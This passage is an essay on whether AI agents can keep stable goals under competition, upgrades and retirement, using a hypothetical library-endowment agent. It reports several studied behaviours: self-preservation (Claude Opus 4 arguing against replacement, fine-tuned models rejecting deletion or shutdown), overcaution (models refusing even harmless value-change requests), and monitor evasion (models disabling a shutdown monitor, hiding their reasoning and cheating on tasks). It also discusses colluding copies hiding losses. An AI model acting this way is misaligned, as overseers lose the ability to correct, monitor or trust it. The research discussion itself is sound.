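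The guarantee can fail when the committed player faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the committed player gets less than the Stackelberg value. The guarantee also requires the committed player to know what the other side wants. If the profit from padding doubles, a builder who is checked 55% of the time expects 0.9 points from padding and 0.55 from honesty, so it starts padding again. The frozen agent's score then falls from 3.45 to 1.45. An owner who could change the agent would raise the rate of checks to about 67%.

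### Agents that can read each other

In a long game, a rival can discover a fixed policy by trial and error. A single deal gives it no such chance, so the agent has to prove in advance how it will behave. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that two players can do this if each submits a computer program that reads the other's code before choosing. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, both could submit this program: if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate, and otherwise defect. Both then get 3 points. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. (*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.)

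Tennenholtz extended this to any game with a finite number of players and actions. Programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it would get if all the others tried to minimize its score, so two agents could agree on an unfair split as well as a fair one.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because a single extra space in the code makes it defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Another approach is to cooperate only after finding a proof, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*,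 formalized this approach so that a computer can check it. Such a program cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough, and no opponent can exploit it.

Language models fit this theory only partly. Anyone with two files of weights can check whether they are identical, but nobody can yet read billions of weights and prove that the model will pay its debts. Two agents that cooperate because their weights match would also have to compare their instructions and memory. Their weights stop matching whenever one side retrains, so this kind of cooperation works better with a frozen agent.

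Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about each other, such as which family of models the other belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They treat this as a danger because cooperating agents can collude against the people who rely on them. If the library agent divides its money among several hired agents and compares their results, two that can recognise each other as copies may hide each other's losses.

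### What the founders should reveal

The library agent's partners want to inspect it before they trust it, but anyone who can run it freely can also search for its mistakes. The founders could publish the rules for checks and payments and keep the weights private. They could also publish a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. An independent auditor would still have to confirm that the agent answering a builder's emails runs on that file, because the fingerprint wouldn't prove it.

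An agent known for staying the same can save its partners money. A builder who spends $2,000 testing how the agent settles disputes could use the result for years, as long as the harness doesn't change the agent's behaviour. An agent that gets a new model every ten weeks would need about five such tests a year. This gives the frozen agent an advantage only when partners care more about predictability than about what a newer agent can do for them.

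Bond trading offers little of this benefit. Dealers gain largely at the agent's expense, have many other customers and don't need to trust it once they have been paid, so the founders have another reason to leave trading to newer agents. Grants suit a frozen policy much better, because the same branches apply every year and have few alternatives. Branches will learn to open for longer if the agent pays for the hours they were actually open, but they will learn to exaggerate if it pays for the hours they claim.

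The trustees' power to overrule the agent makes its commitments less believable. A builder who wants more money can ignore the agent's final offer and wait for the trustees to give in. But if the trustees couldn't overrule the agent, nobody could stop a branch that had found a way to cheat. The deed could let the trustees suspend payments at any time but forbid them to improve an offer the agent has made. They could then block a fraud without giving the builder any reason to hold out.

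## Does long-run competition favour agents that care less about preserving their goals?

Even if nobody finds a way to cheat the library agent, its endowment will matter less over time if other funds grow faster, and caring about a fixed purpose may slow a fund's growth. Suppose a hundred endowments start with equal money and different purposes. Some spend months testing each new AI model before letting it manage the money, while others install every new model on the day it comes out and accept whatever goals it has. If the funds that skip the tests grow faster, most of the money will eventually belong to funds whose founders didn't care what happened to their purpose.

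### Why patience may not be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of this worry in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Some spend part of their resources on things they enjoy, such as play and humour, while others spend everything on copying themselves and gradually crowd out the rest. In one scenario, minds keep replacing parts of themselves with more efficient modules until no conscious mind is left. Bostrom argued that, under some conditions, only worldwide coordination could prevent this.

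In Bostrom's scenarios, agents lose out when they spend resources acting on their values. The usual reply is that a patient agent can wait. The library endowment could reinvest everything for a century, just as a fund run only for growth would, and then open libraries with the proceeds. The strategy-stealing assumption relies on the same reasoning. Keeping a goal without acting on it takes almost no resources. In a race to settle distant galaxies, a common example in these debates, instructions about what to do on arrival might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind a probe without them.

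Waiting works only if whoever controls the money in a century still wants to fund libraries. By then the endowment will have replaced its AI many times, and each new agent must share that goal as well as invest competently. Making sure of this takes time and money, and sometimes means turning down the most capable model because nobody can tell what its goals are. A rival fund that accepts any powerful successor can skip this work and use that model. The library endowment can't do the same without giving up its purpose.

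Carlsmith lists indifference to value drift as one way good values could lose even if people learn to align AI systems reliably. An agent that doesn't care what its successors value saves the resources that others use to control them. His most extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which makes no sense for anyone who wants to use the galaxy. Nobody could bargain with a locust for less waste, because it has no other use for the resources. Carlsmith suspects that competition pulls agents in that direction even if nobody builds a locust deliberately, because agents that come to value growth for its own sake may outgrow those that treat it as a means.

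### How much fidelity selection favours

Complete indifference to preserving goals has a drawback too. If an agent's successors share nothing with it, their power doesn't advance its goals. Agents that make faithful successors have more descendants like themselves, but agents that insist on perfect fidelity grow more slowly. These pressures should favour an intermediate level of fidelity, somewhat below the highest that agents could achieve.

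This example uses invented numbers to show how this could work. Three lines of agents start with equal influence. The frozen line never changes, the careful upgrader tests each new model's goals before adopting it, and the free updater adopts every new model immediately. If a line's influence grows at a rate *g*, and a fraction *d* drifts to other goals each year, the influence still serving its original goals after *t* years is proportional to *e*^((*g* − *d*)*t*). The last three rows show that influence as a share of the three lines' total influence, including the part that has drifted.

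| | Frozen line | Careful upgrader | Free updater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth (*g*) | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Yearly loss to drift (*d*) | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| Growth of influence serving the original goals | 5% | 19% | 10% |
| Share serving the original goals after 10 years | 7.8% | 31.5% | 12.8% |
| After 20 years | 1.3% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| After 50 years | 0.004% | 4.6% | 0.05% |

The careful upgrader preserves the most influence for its original goals. After 20 years, the influence serving those goals is about 45 times what it was at the start, compared with 7.4 times for the free updater's original goals and 2.7 times for the frozen line's. But the careful upgrader's share of all influence rises slightly in the first few years and then falls, because the free updater's total grows faster. By year 50, the free updater controls 92% of all influence, and nearly all of that serves goals it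 didn't have at the start.

Updating serves the original goals better than freezing whenever it adds more growth than it loses to drift. Careful upgrading adds 15 percentage points of growth here, so it beats freezing as long as drift stays below 15% a year. Even free updating beats freezing, with 10% growth net of drift compared with 5%, but it would do worse than freezing if drift rose from 15% to 25%.

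Drift may also come in sudden jumps. If each yearly upgrade carried a 1% chance of losing the goal completely, the average result would be about the same as if 1% of the goal were lost each year. But after 50 upgrades there would be a 39% chance that the whole goal had been lost. An owner who has only one agent and can't bear that risk might reasonably freeze it, even when upgrading does better on average.

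The best level of fidelity also depends on how much an agent gains by moving quickly. Suppose a new kind of network comes out, and the free updater grows by 45% that year while the careful upgrader is still running tests. Influence serving the free updater's original goals grows by 30%, compared with 19% for the careful upgrader. For that year, even an agent that cares only about its original goals would do better to skip the tests. The same applies when new territory or a new market opens up and the first to arrive take most of it. New designs are also the hardest to check, because tests built for older ones may not work on them. Once agents have claimed all the resources and know the available designs well, they gain little by rushing and can put more effort into fidelity.

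This account of when fidelity is an advantage is speculative, and nobody has measured how much fidelity is best for real agents. Today's most powerful societies aren't the ones that try hardest to control what their members believe, which gives the account some loose historical support. But those societies differ in many other ways, and people often leave authoritarian countries for reasons unrelated to how stable their values are.

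Because the free updater lets its values drift, some of its successors may come to care about preserving their own goals. They will then start running tests, which will slow them down. The line stays fast only if competition removes those successors, or if its agents pass on their indifference to goal preservation more reliably than their other values.

### Selection when no agent is trying to win

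Selection can change a population even if every agent in it stays the same. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their instructions, which never changed during an agent's life. In each of 25 rounds, they answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and received 100 units of currency. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one with a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's instructions.

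In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%, and the surviving instructions told agents to work step by step. In the other market, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token an agent wrote cost one unit. Agents halved their output, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In eight of that market's ten runs, every surviving agent descended from the same founder. The agents never learned the payment rules or whether their answers were right, so they could not have planned these changes.

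When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That increase could be chance, since there were only ten runs, but the rewriting process may itself favour careful instructions. Such a bias would explain part of the rise to 94%, but not the fall to 10%.

Accuracy disappeared from the token market because working out the right answer took tokens and earned nothing, even though nobody wanted wrong answers. Testing a successor's goals also costs money, so a market that doesn't pay for such tests could eliminate the agents that run them. The experiment didn't test this, and its agents never made their own successors. In many real markets, customers would notice wrong answers and go elsewhere, but a change of goals would be harder for them to notice, especially if the agent's work remained good.

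Faithful copying leaves less variation for selection to act on. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), outcomes depended mostly on chance and starting conditions when models passed on their beliefs without mutation. Small random changes between generations were enough for selection to favour deceptive beliefs. But perfect copying wouldn't remove selection entirely, because selection can still act on differences that exist at the start. Even if none of the three lines above drifted, the fastest-growing one would win.

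People disagree about what this kind of selection would favour. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection made organisms selfish because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness. That should produce systems that are submissive, flatter their users and don't desire control. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise argues that training is the main selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but suggests that replacement based on performance in use could become more important later.

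This makes a locust an unlikely rival for the library agent in the near future. A more likely rival is an agent that pleases library directors by approving whatever they ask for. Directors would prefer it, even though the endowment's purpose would suffer. Selection for usefulness also works only where users can tell whether they got what they needed. Agents in the token market received the same payment for every answer, even though nine out of ten answers were wrong by the end.

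### What could end the advantage

If an agent could preserve its goals without using extra resources, caring less about preserving them would save it nothing. An agent might manage this by keeping its goals in a separate component and upgrading everything else, but current language models aren't built this way.

Checking a successor's goals could also become easy without any such component. Agents much more capable than today's would better understand how goals arise in a network, and they could reuse that knowledge for every later successor. They would also have strong reasons to check, since a powerful successor with different goals might turn against them. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an agent that couldn't check its successor might decide not to build one. If agents solved the problem after a few generations, selection would have had little time to act. Any small slowdown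 that remained would then matter little. If testing lowered the careful upgrader's growth by 0.1 percentage points, to 24.9%, it would be only 5% smaller than the free updater after 50 years.

However, checking that a successor keeps the same goals may get harder as agents improve. A superintelligent agent could probably check a mind of human ability in minutes, but its successor will be smarter than it is and may have an unfamiliar design. If each new design needs new methods of checking, agents that preserve their goals will have to keep devoting resources to it. The argument seems to depend mainly on whether this happens, and we can't settle that by studying today's models, because people still do most of the checking and don't yet have reliable methods.

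Slower agents would also be safer if defence were easier than attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks this is perhaps 80% likely to be true in space, and concludes that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this. Strong defences would protect what an agent already has, but its share could still fall. The frozen line in the table loses nothing to attackers, but its share drops to 1.3% in 20 years because the others grow. Defence helps most after unclaimed resources run out.

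A slowdown in progress would have a similar effect. Once there were no better models to adopt, the free updater would lose its advantage and the shares would stop changing. The frozen line would keep 7.8% if that happened after ten years and 1.3% if it took twenty. A race across space also has a time limit, because the expansion of the universe carries most galaxies out of reach before any probe could arrive, so a speed disadvantage of one part in a trillion would never add up to enough to matter. The library endowment's disadvantage is far larger, and nothing in the model releases of 2026 suggests that AI progress is about to stop.

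### Whether constant updating makes a system rigid

The illustration assumes that the free updater can keep improving at 25% a year. The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to doubt this in *Why Does Software Rot?*. He hypothesises that as a system adapts to particular circumstances, it becomes more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. He sees this in software, brains, product designs and species. If AI systems age in the same way, constant updating will eventually stop improving them, and an owner who kept an early copy could start again from that. In *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy run by emulated human brains, Hanson expected old emulations to become fragile after a few subjective centuries and fresh copies of young people to replace them.

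The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), rejected the hypothesis. Linux began as an operating-system kernel for one type of personal computer. By 2015, more than 14,000 programmers had contributed over 20 million lines to it, and it also ran Android phones and much of the internet. So many people could work on it because the code is modular. If a phone has no sound, for example, a programmer can look in the few thousand lines that control sound and ignore the rest. Lemire points out that if updates did damage, heavily developed software would age faster than software people rarely touch. He believes the opposite happens, and he expects older AI systems to be better than younger ones at most things.

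Hanson replied by separating a system's content from its architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. On this view, Linux has lasted because its core design still suits the job. When a job needs a different core, people usually have to start from scratch, and Hanson thinks this happens too often to blame on young programmers who like writing new code. Lemire mentions companies that replaced Oracle's database because Oracle hadn't designed it to run on thousands of servers. But he denies that the database had got worse, and being unsuited to a new job is different from being damaged by updates.

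Neural networks show something like Hanson's rigidity, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The network gets worse at learning new things whether or not it remembers old ones, which distinguishes this from catastrophic forgetting. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained small language models on eight languages in turn, switching after five billion tokens of each. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it improved and then discarded it.

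At first, practice on other languages made most of the models quicker at learning Vietnamese, but eventually all of them slowed down. The smallest models began to decline right after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights after the seventh. With *P* as the number of weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, the decline started after about

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83

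blocks of five billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore postpones the decline by a factor of about 1.8. A model with a billion weights would start to decline after roughly 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about nine trillion.

These figures aren't yet evidence of a serious handicap for the leading developers. The largest model that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested had 314 million weights, and the effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. If the formula held for a model with a trillion weights, which is a huge extrapolation, the decline would start only after about 540 trillion tokens. Changing the training data less abruptly may also help, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks stay able to learn for longer when their tasks change gradually. But mixing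 all eight languages didn't prevent the decline in the three smallest models. Possible remedies include limiting the growth of the weights and periodically resetting units that have become nearly inactive.

Biology also suggests that rigidity is avoidable. Individual animals age, but some generalist species have kept adapting for a very long time. Hanson accepts them as an exception but suspects that keeping them adaptable requires large, continual evolutionary sacrifices.

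A network's declining ability to learn would mainly handicap an agent that keeps training the same network. Most rivals that keep retraining are a series of separate models, so their developers can start again with a fresh network when the old one stops learning well. The developers then have to pay for a full training run and teach the new network its goals again, and the goals could drift in the process.

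The library agent's weights stay fixed, so its owners could resume training it decades later and it would learn about as readily as on the day they froze it. As with any training, this could change its goals. A copy of its base model, saved before it was trained to follow instructions, might learn more easily, but that copy may never have had the goal the auditors approved.

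## Who presses for frozen agents to be updated or replaced, and what could relieve the pressure?

An owner can keep an agent frozen only while somebody keeps running it. If the library's founders rent the agent's model from an AI company, that company (the operator) decides when to switch it off. If they run the weights on their own machines, nobody can withdraw the model, but its software will still need security fixes and the trustees may want something better. The agent itself may also respond to a proposed change.

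### Why operators withdraw old models

Keeping an old model available costs more per user as people move to newer ones. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to how many it serves. If keeping one model online cost $1 million a year regardless of use, the annual cost per user would rise from $1 to $1,000 as the number of users fell from a million to a thousand.

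Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, according to its developer page *Model deprecations*. In 2026 it retired Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, each 12 to 14 months after the date in the model's name. It gives customers at least 60 days' notice. If the library agent ran on one of these models, its auditors would have to repeat months of testing about once a year. OpenAI shut down a round of models in 2026 to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum.

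An operator can also disrupt a frozen agent without changing its model. In October 2026 Anthropic released a version of its programming interface that rejects "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A harness that relied on the setting would have to change or stay on an older version of the interface.

For founders who run downloaded weights themselves, the pressure comes from the program that serves the model, which will have security faults like any other software. Somebody has to fix those faults, but the fixes don't change the weights, so the agent can stay frozen. For a year, *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using downloaded models. Until September 2025, the most common version changed as Ollama released new ones, but after that, old versions dominated. Other weaknesses are in the model itself, such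 as KataGo's blindness to rings of stones, and the owner of a frozen agent can only work around those.

### How quickly users leave

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers, counting only papers that used a model as part of their method. Use of a model typically rose, peaked and then fell. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 after a year and a half. A model's lifespan, defined as the time its use stays above half its peak, was 23% shorter with each later release year. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have a lifespan less than half as long.

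Open models fared much the same, and release year predicted a model's lifespan better than openness, size or design did. The study can't establish that better models caused the decline, and it doesn't count researchers who use an old model without citing it.

Businesses seem to add new models faster than they remove old ones. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, based its *State of AI Engineering* on records from more than a thousand customers. In March 2026, 22% of these organisations still used GPT-4o, and it still received more of their requests than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% in its first month, yet 19% still used Sonnet 4.5. Over 70% of organisations used at least three models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 still receive some requests despite the release of newer models, though it warns that a single snapshot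 can't measure how slowly customers switch.

### When both operators would rather stand still

The rate at which customers switch largely determines whether an operator can afford to freeze. Suppose two companies run agents for endowments and share a market worth $10 million a year. If their agents are equally good, each gets half. If only one company updates, it gets $8 million and its rival $2 million. Updating costs $2 million for training and a new audit. Each cell gives company A's profit and then company B's, in millions of dollars:

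| | B freezes | B updates |
|---|---|---|
| A freezes | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| A updates | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

Company A earns $1 million more by updating, whatever Company B does, and the same is true of B. So both update and earn $3 million each, although each would have earned $5 million if neither had updated. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which updating is defection.

If the market is worth *M*, a company that updates alone gets a share *s*, and updating costs *c*, then updating pays when

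*c* < (*s* − 1/2)*M*.

In this example, updating is worthwhile if it costs less than $3 million, so a company would pay $2 million to do it. If customers were slower to switch and a lone updater got only 60% of the market, the limit would fall to $1 million and both companies would freeze their agents. Customers who are slow to switch, like Datadog's, therefore protect frozen agents, as long as those who keep an old model also keep paying for it.

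Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about races of this kind, because everyone in them would prefer to stop and so would welcome a reliable agreement. The two companies could publish fingerprints of their weights to show that neither had updated its agent. But a third company could enter the market with a newer agent, and competition law might forbid an agreement not to improve a product.

The table also assumes that updates only move customers from one company to the other. If better agents attracted new business and the market grew to $16 million when both companies updated, each would earn $6 million and neither would want to keep its agent frozen. A growing market is probably a better description of most of today's market, given how much more work new models can do. The table also doesn't fit a company that wants the most capable model for its own sake. An operator with no rivals would still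 have a reason to retire a model that few people used.

### GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them said they needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

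GPT-4o's return lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a revolt among them, partly over the newer model's colder personality. OpenAI said it had used their feedback to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and adjustable warmth. The newer models therefore had some of what users liked about GPT-4o, which made it easier for OpenAI to retire it.

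A critic quoted by VentureBeat saw the protests as evidence against the model, arguing that GPT-4o catered to people's preferences so well that it led them to resist its retirement. If so, an agent's popularity is poor evidence that its goals deserve preserving.

GPT-4o remained available to developers through OpenAI's programming interface, so it could still top Datadog's March figures. The two measures count different things, but defaults probably explain much of the contrast. ChatGPT users had to choose the old model, whereas a company's software keeps calling it until someone edits the code. GPT-5.1 lasted even less time in ChatGPT. OpenAI retired it on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

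Anthropic has gone furthest in preserving old models. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models.

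Safety was one of Anthropic's reasons. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered no ethical option, it sometimes acted in ways Anthropic considered misaligned. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to behave this way if retirement is less final.

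Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and to developers who asked for it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also describes a newsletter for the model's weekly essays, planned to run for at least three months. Anthropic set it up because the model had said in its interview that it wanted to keep sharing its reflections. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. Because of the cost, Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

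### What a stored model can still influence

A stored model's goals affect nothing while nobody runs it. Preservation keeps its capability intact, so somebody could still restore it. Opus 3 has more influence because people still talk to it and read its essays, but it doesn't decide much.

People who revive an old model usually want it for their own purposes. In *Scrapyard AI*, Böhlen and Krishna (2026) describe superseded models as economically discarded but still useful, a cheap material for artists and researchers. They used Llama 4 Maverick to describe the damage that mines do to landscapes in satellite images. This gave the model some relevance, but the artists set the project's aims.

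A stored agent could keep some influence if a rule required people to consult it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution restarting its original system for an important decision should run several copies and give each the arguments in a different order. If their answers depend on the order, something is wrong with the process. The library's deed could require the trustees to consult the stored agent in this way about any change to the grant rules. The agent would then affect a few important decisions while newer agents did the daily work, as long as the trustees kept hardware and software that could run it.

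### How models respond to proposed changes

Some current models decline to help make large changes to AI values. One researcher spent a day asking models to write scripts and training examples that would change how an AI system behaves. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 usually refused to change the system's values in ways that sounded harmful, while other companies' models usually agreed. The Claude models also refused some harmless control requests, so part of the effect came from the odd wording of the questions. They also complied with some requests very similar to those they refused. The researcher tried only three prompts for each combination of model, change and justification, and collected one answer to each prompt.

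The researcher worried that if AI systems did most AI research and refused to help correct a model with bad values, the correction might not happen. Developers could keep a second set of models that don't refuse. A commenter objected that compliance can also be catastrophic, since the person asking for the change may have worse values than the model.

Other evidence suggests that what a model resists depends on what it takes itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained copies of five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five descriptions of "I". The descriptions identified the model with its weights, the process now running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues stated when each kind of self would end but expressed no wish to prevent it.

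The researchers then proposed changes to the models. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject having them deleted, and those trained to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. Models trained to identify with their goal became only 8 points more likely to reject a new one. Resistance to changes in other attributes mostly fell, so the training shifted which changes the models resisted without making them more resistant in general.

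Models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74% of answers if an identical copy would replace them, but in 18% if the replacement was unrelated. Models that identified with their goals approved in 95% of answers if the replacement was identical and 52% if it was unrelated. When Hao and Ho gave models control over a successor, those that identified with something that could exist in several copies tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves.

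These choices were made in short written scenarios and had no real consequences, but they suggest that founders who expect to replace an agent's weights shouldn't train it to identify with them. An agent that identifies with keeping libraries open might accept new weights more readily, though it would still have a reason to oppose a change to the deed.

### Goals that accept updates

A more direct approach is to give an agent what researchers call a corrigible goal, one that gives it no incentive to avoid changes that arrive through designated channels. Simple rules don't achieve this. If designers penalise the library agent for refusing an update, it may disconnect the channel before one arrives, and it may misbehave on purpose to provoke an update if they reward it for accepting.

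Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows how to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The agent first gets a free option to refuse updates, which makes it pointless to spend effort blocking them. Its reward for each action then becomes the long-run value, by its original goal, that it would expect from that action if it refused any update. It receives this reward as soon as it chooses, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus *δ* for accepting:

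*R*(action, refuse) = *Q*(action, refuse)

*R*(action, accept) = *Q*(action, refuse) + *δ*

*Q* is the expected long-run value. The agent also becomes myopic, meaning that it cares only about the reward for its present choice and not about rewards it might lose later. Here is how this could work for the library agent, with invented values and a bonus of 0.1:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
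|---|---|---|
| Pay grants, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Pay grants, accept updates | 6 | 10.1 |
| Block the channel first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Block the channel first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

If the agent had its original goal and had to accept any update that arrived, it would block the channel, because that would score 9 points instead of 6. After the transformation, it does best by paying the grants and accepting updates. Blocking still loses it a point and no longer gains it anything.

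Hudson proves that, until an update arrives, the transformed agent serves the original goal as well as an untransformed one would, and that no other corrigible goal does better. The proof assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. It doesn't cover agents that value keeping their goal for its own sake. An extension penalises the agent for creating successors that aren't corrigible.

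In one experiment, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1%, and attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, because the transformation removed only the resistance to correcting the flawed goal and left the goal itself in place. Hudson gave language models the transformed goal only in prompts, so it is unknown how well they would learn such a goal in training.

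Corrigibility works against the purpose of freezing. The founders want the library agent to keep its goal even if later trustees prefer sports grounds, but a corrigible agent would switch to sports grounds if the trustees sent the change through the right channel. Hudson warns that someone could use corrigibility to turn a widely beneficial goal towards private interests, and says society must decide who may send updates and which updates to allow.

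Founders could still make the agent corrigible, so that it wouldn't resist correction, but keep the channel for corrections closed or open it only when the trustees, the auditors and a court all agree. The goal would be about as secure as the rules for the channel. That seems safer to me than relying on the agent to resist changes, since the auditors may have missed a mistake that somebody will later need to fix.

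### Approving the change procedure in advance

Regulators of medical devices have faced a similar problem. A program that looks for tumours in scans may improve with new data, but fully reviewing every new version would take too long. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, an arrangement Congress wrote into law in 2022.

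The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make and includes a risk assessment. It also describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and test the result, including the scores a new version must reach. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that follow it without applying again. Anything outside the plan needs a new review, and the device's intended use must stay the same.

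The library's founders could adopt a similar rule, under which the trustees would test a newer model on 500 old applications each year. They would adopt it only if the share of money going to rural branches changed by less than two percentage points and no payment violated the deed. This would let the agent improve without a new debate each time, and the trustees couldn't lower the standard just because a new model was impressive.

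A tumour detector's answers can eventually be compared with confirmed diagnoses, but nobody has an equally good way to check whether an agent still puts libraries first. A new model could pass all 500 cases and still behave differently on an application unlike any of them. The plan makes upgrading more orderly, but it protects only against changes that its tests can detect.

A rule that applied to every operator would also reduce the pressure to update. In the earlier example, suppose the law required an extra audit that raised the cost of an update from $2 million to $3.5 million. A company that updated alone would then earn $4.5 million instead of the $5 million it could earn by freezing, so neither company would update. But customers would lose improvements they wanted.

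### Ending the competition

A dominant institution, which no rival can overtake, could remove the pressure completely by keeping AI systems that are less effective but have more stable goals. If it stopped improving its AI, it would also never have to judge a system more capable than its testers.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution can rely on an old AI system only while nobody else builds a better one. The old system may be unable to understand what a much more capable one is planning, which makes the newer one hard to supervise. The institution might therefore have to keep its own AI at the frontier or ban anything more capable. Enforcing a ban would take enough surveillance to stop others from developing more advanced technology.

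They argue that this would be affordable. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so one AI watcher for each person would have cost around $88,000 per person a year. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same watcher might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year. They think an institution could probably manage with much less, mainly by controlling powerful weapons and unauthorised space travel. They claim that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

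Carlsmith finds this kind of central control frightening, even though he thinks the best futures would need to restrain some competitors. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children to stop them overthrowing him. People who call for central control tend to imagine their favourite version, but they may get a totalitarian or incompetent one. Even a well-meaning institution could behave like an old guild, suppressing newcomers who do better work and ending experiments that help a society learn. It would also need great foresight, because competition can return through factions inside the institution.

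Protection on this scale would make little sense for the library endowment, because an institution that could ban better agents to protect its own frozen one could also decide what the libraries were allowed to lend.

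## Could an agent in principle upgrade itself and keep its goals?

The simplest proposal for upgrading an agent without changing its goal is to lock the part that contains the goal and improve everything else. A commenter on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), an early paper on AI systems that rewrite themselves, sketched a design with a fixed procedure for thinking, a fixed procedure for deciding that contains the goal, and a database of beliefs that can grow. The commenter also noticed that this design is vulnerable because the goal makes sense only in terms of certain beliefs, and beliefs change.

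### Why locking the goal may not be enough

Current language models have no separate goal component to lock. Even if an agent had one, the founders would still have to decide what else to lock. *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes between changing a low-level rule, changing a rule that controls other rules, and changing the norm by which a system evaluates its own revisions. For the library agent, these might be how it values a bond, when it asks for a second valuation, and the standard it uses to decide whether a new version of itself is an improvement. If that standard can change, the agent could keep the deed word for word and still approve a version that interprets it differently.

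Perrier (2026) makes a related mathematical argument in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that a system that can edit its own evaluators also alters how it recognises its later self as a continuation. The founders would therefore want something outside the agent to compare it against, such as an unaltered copy.

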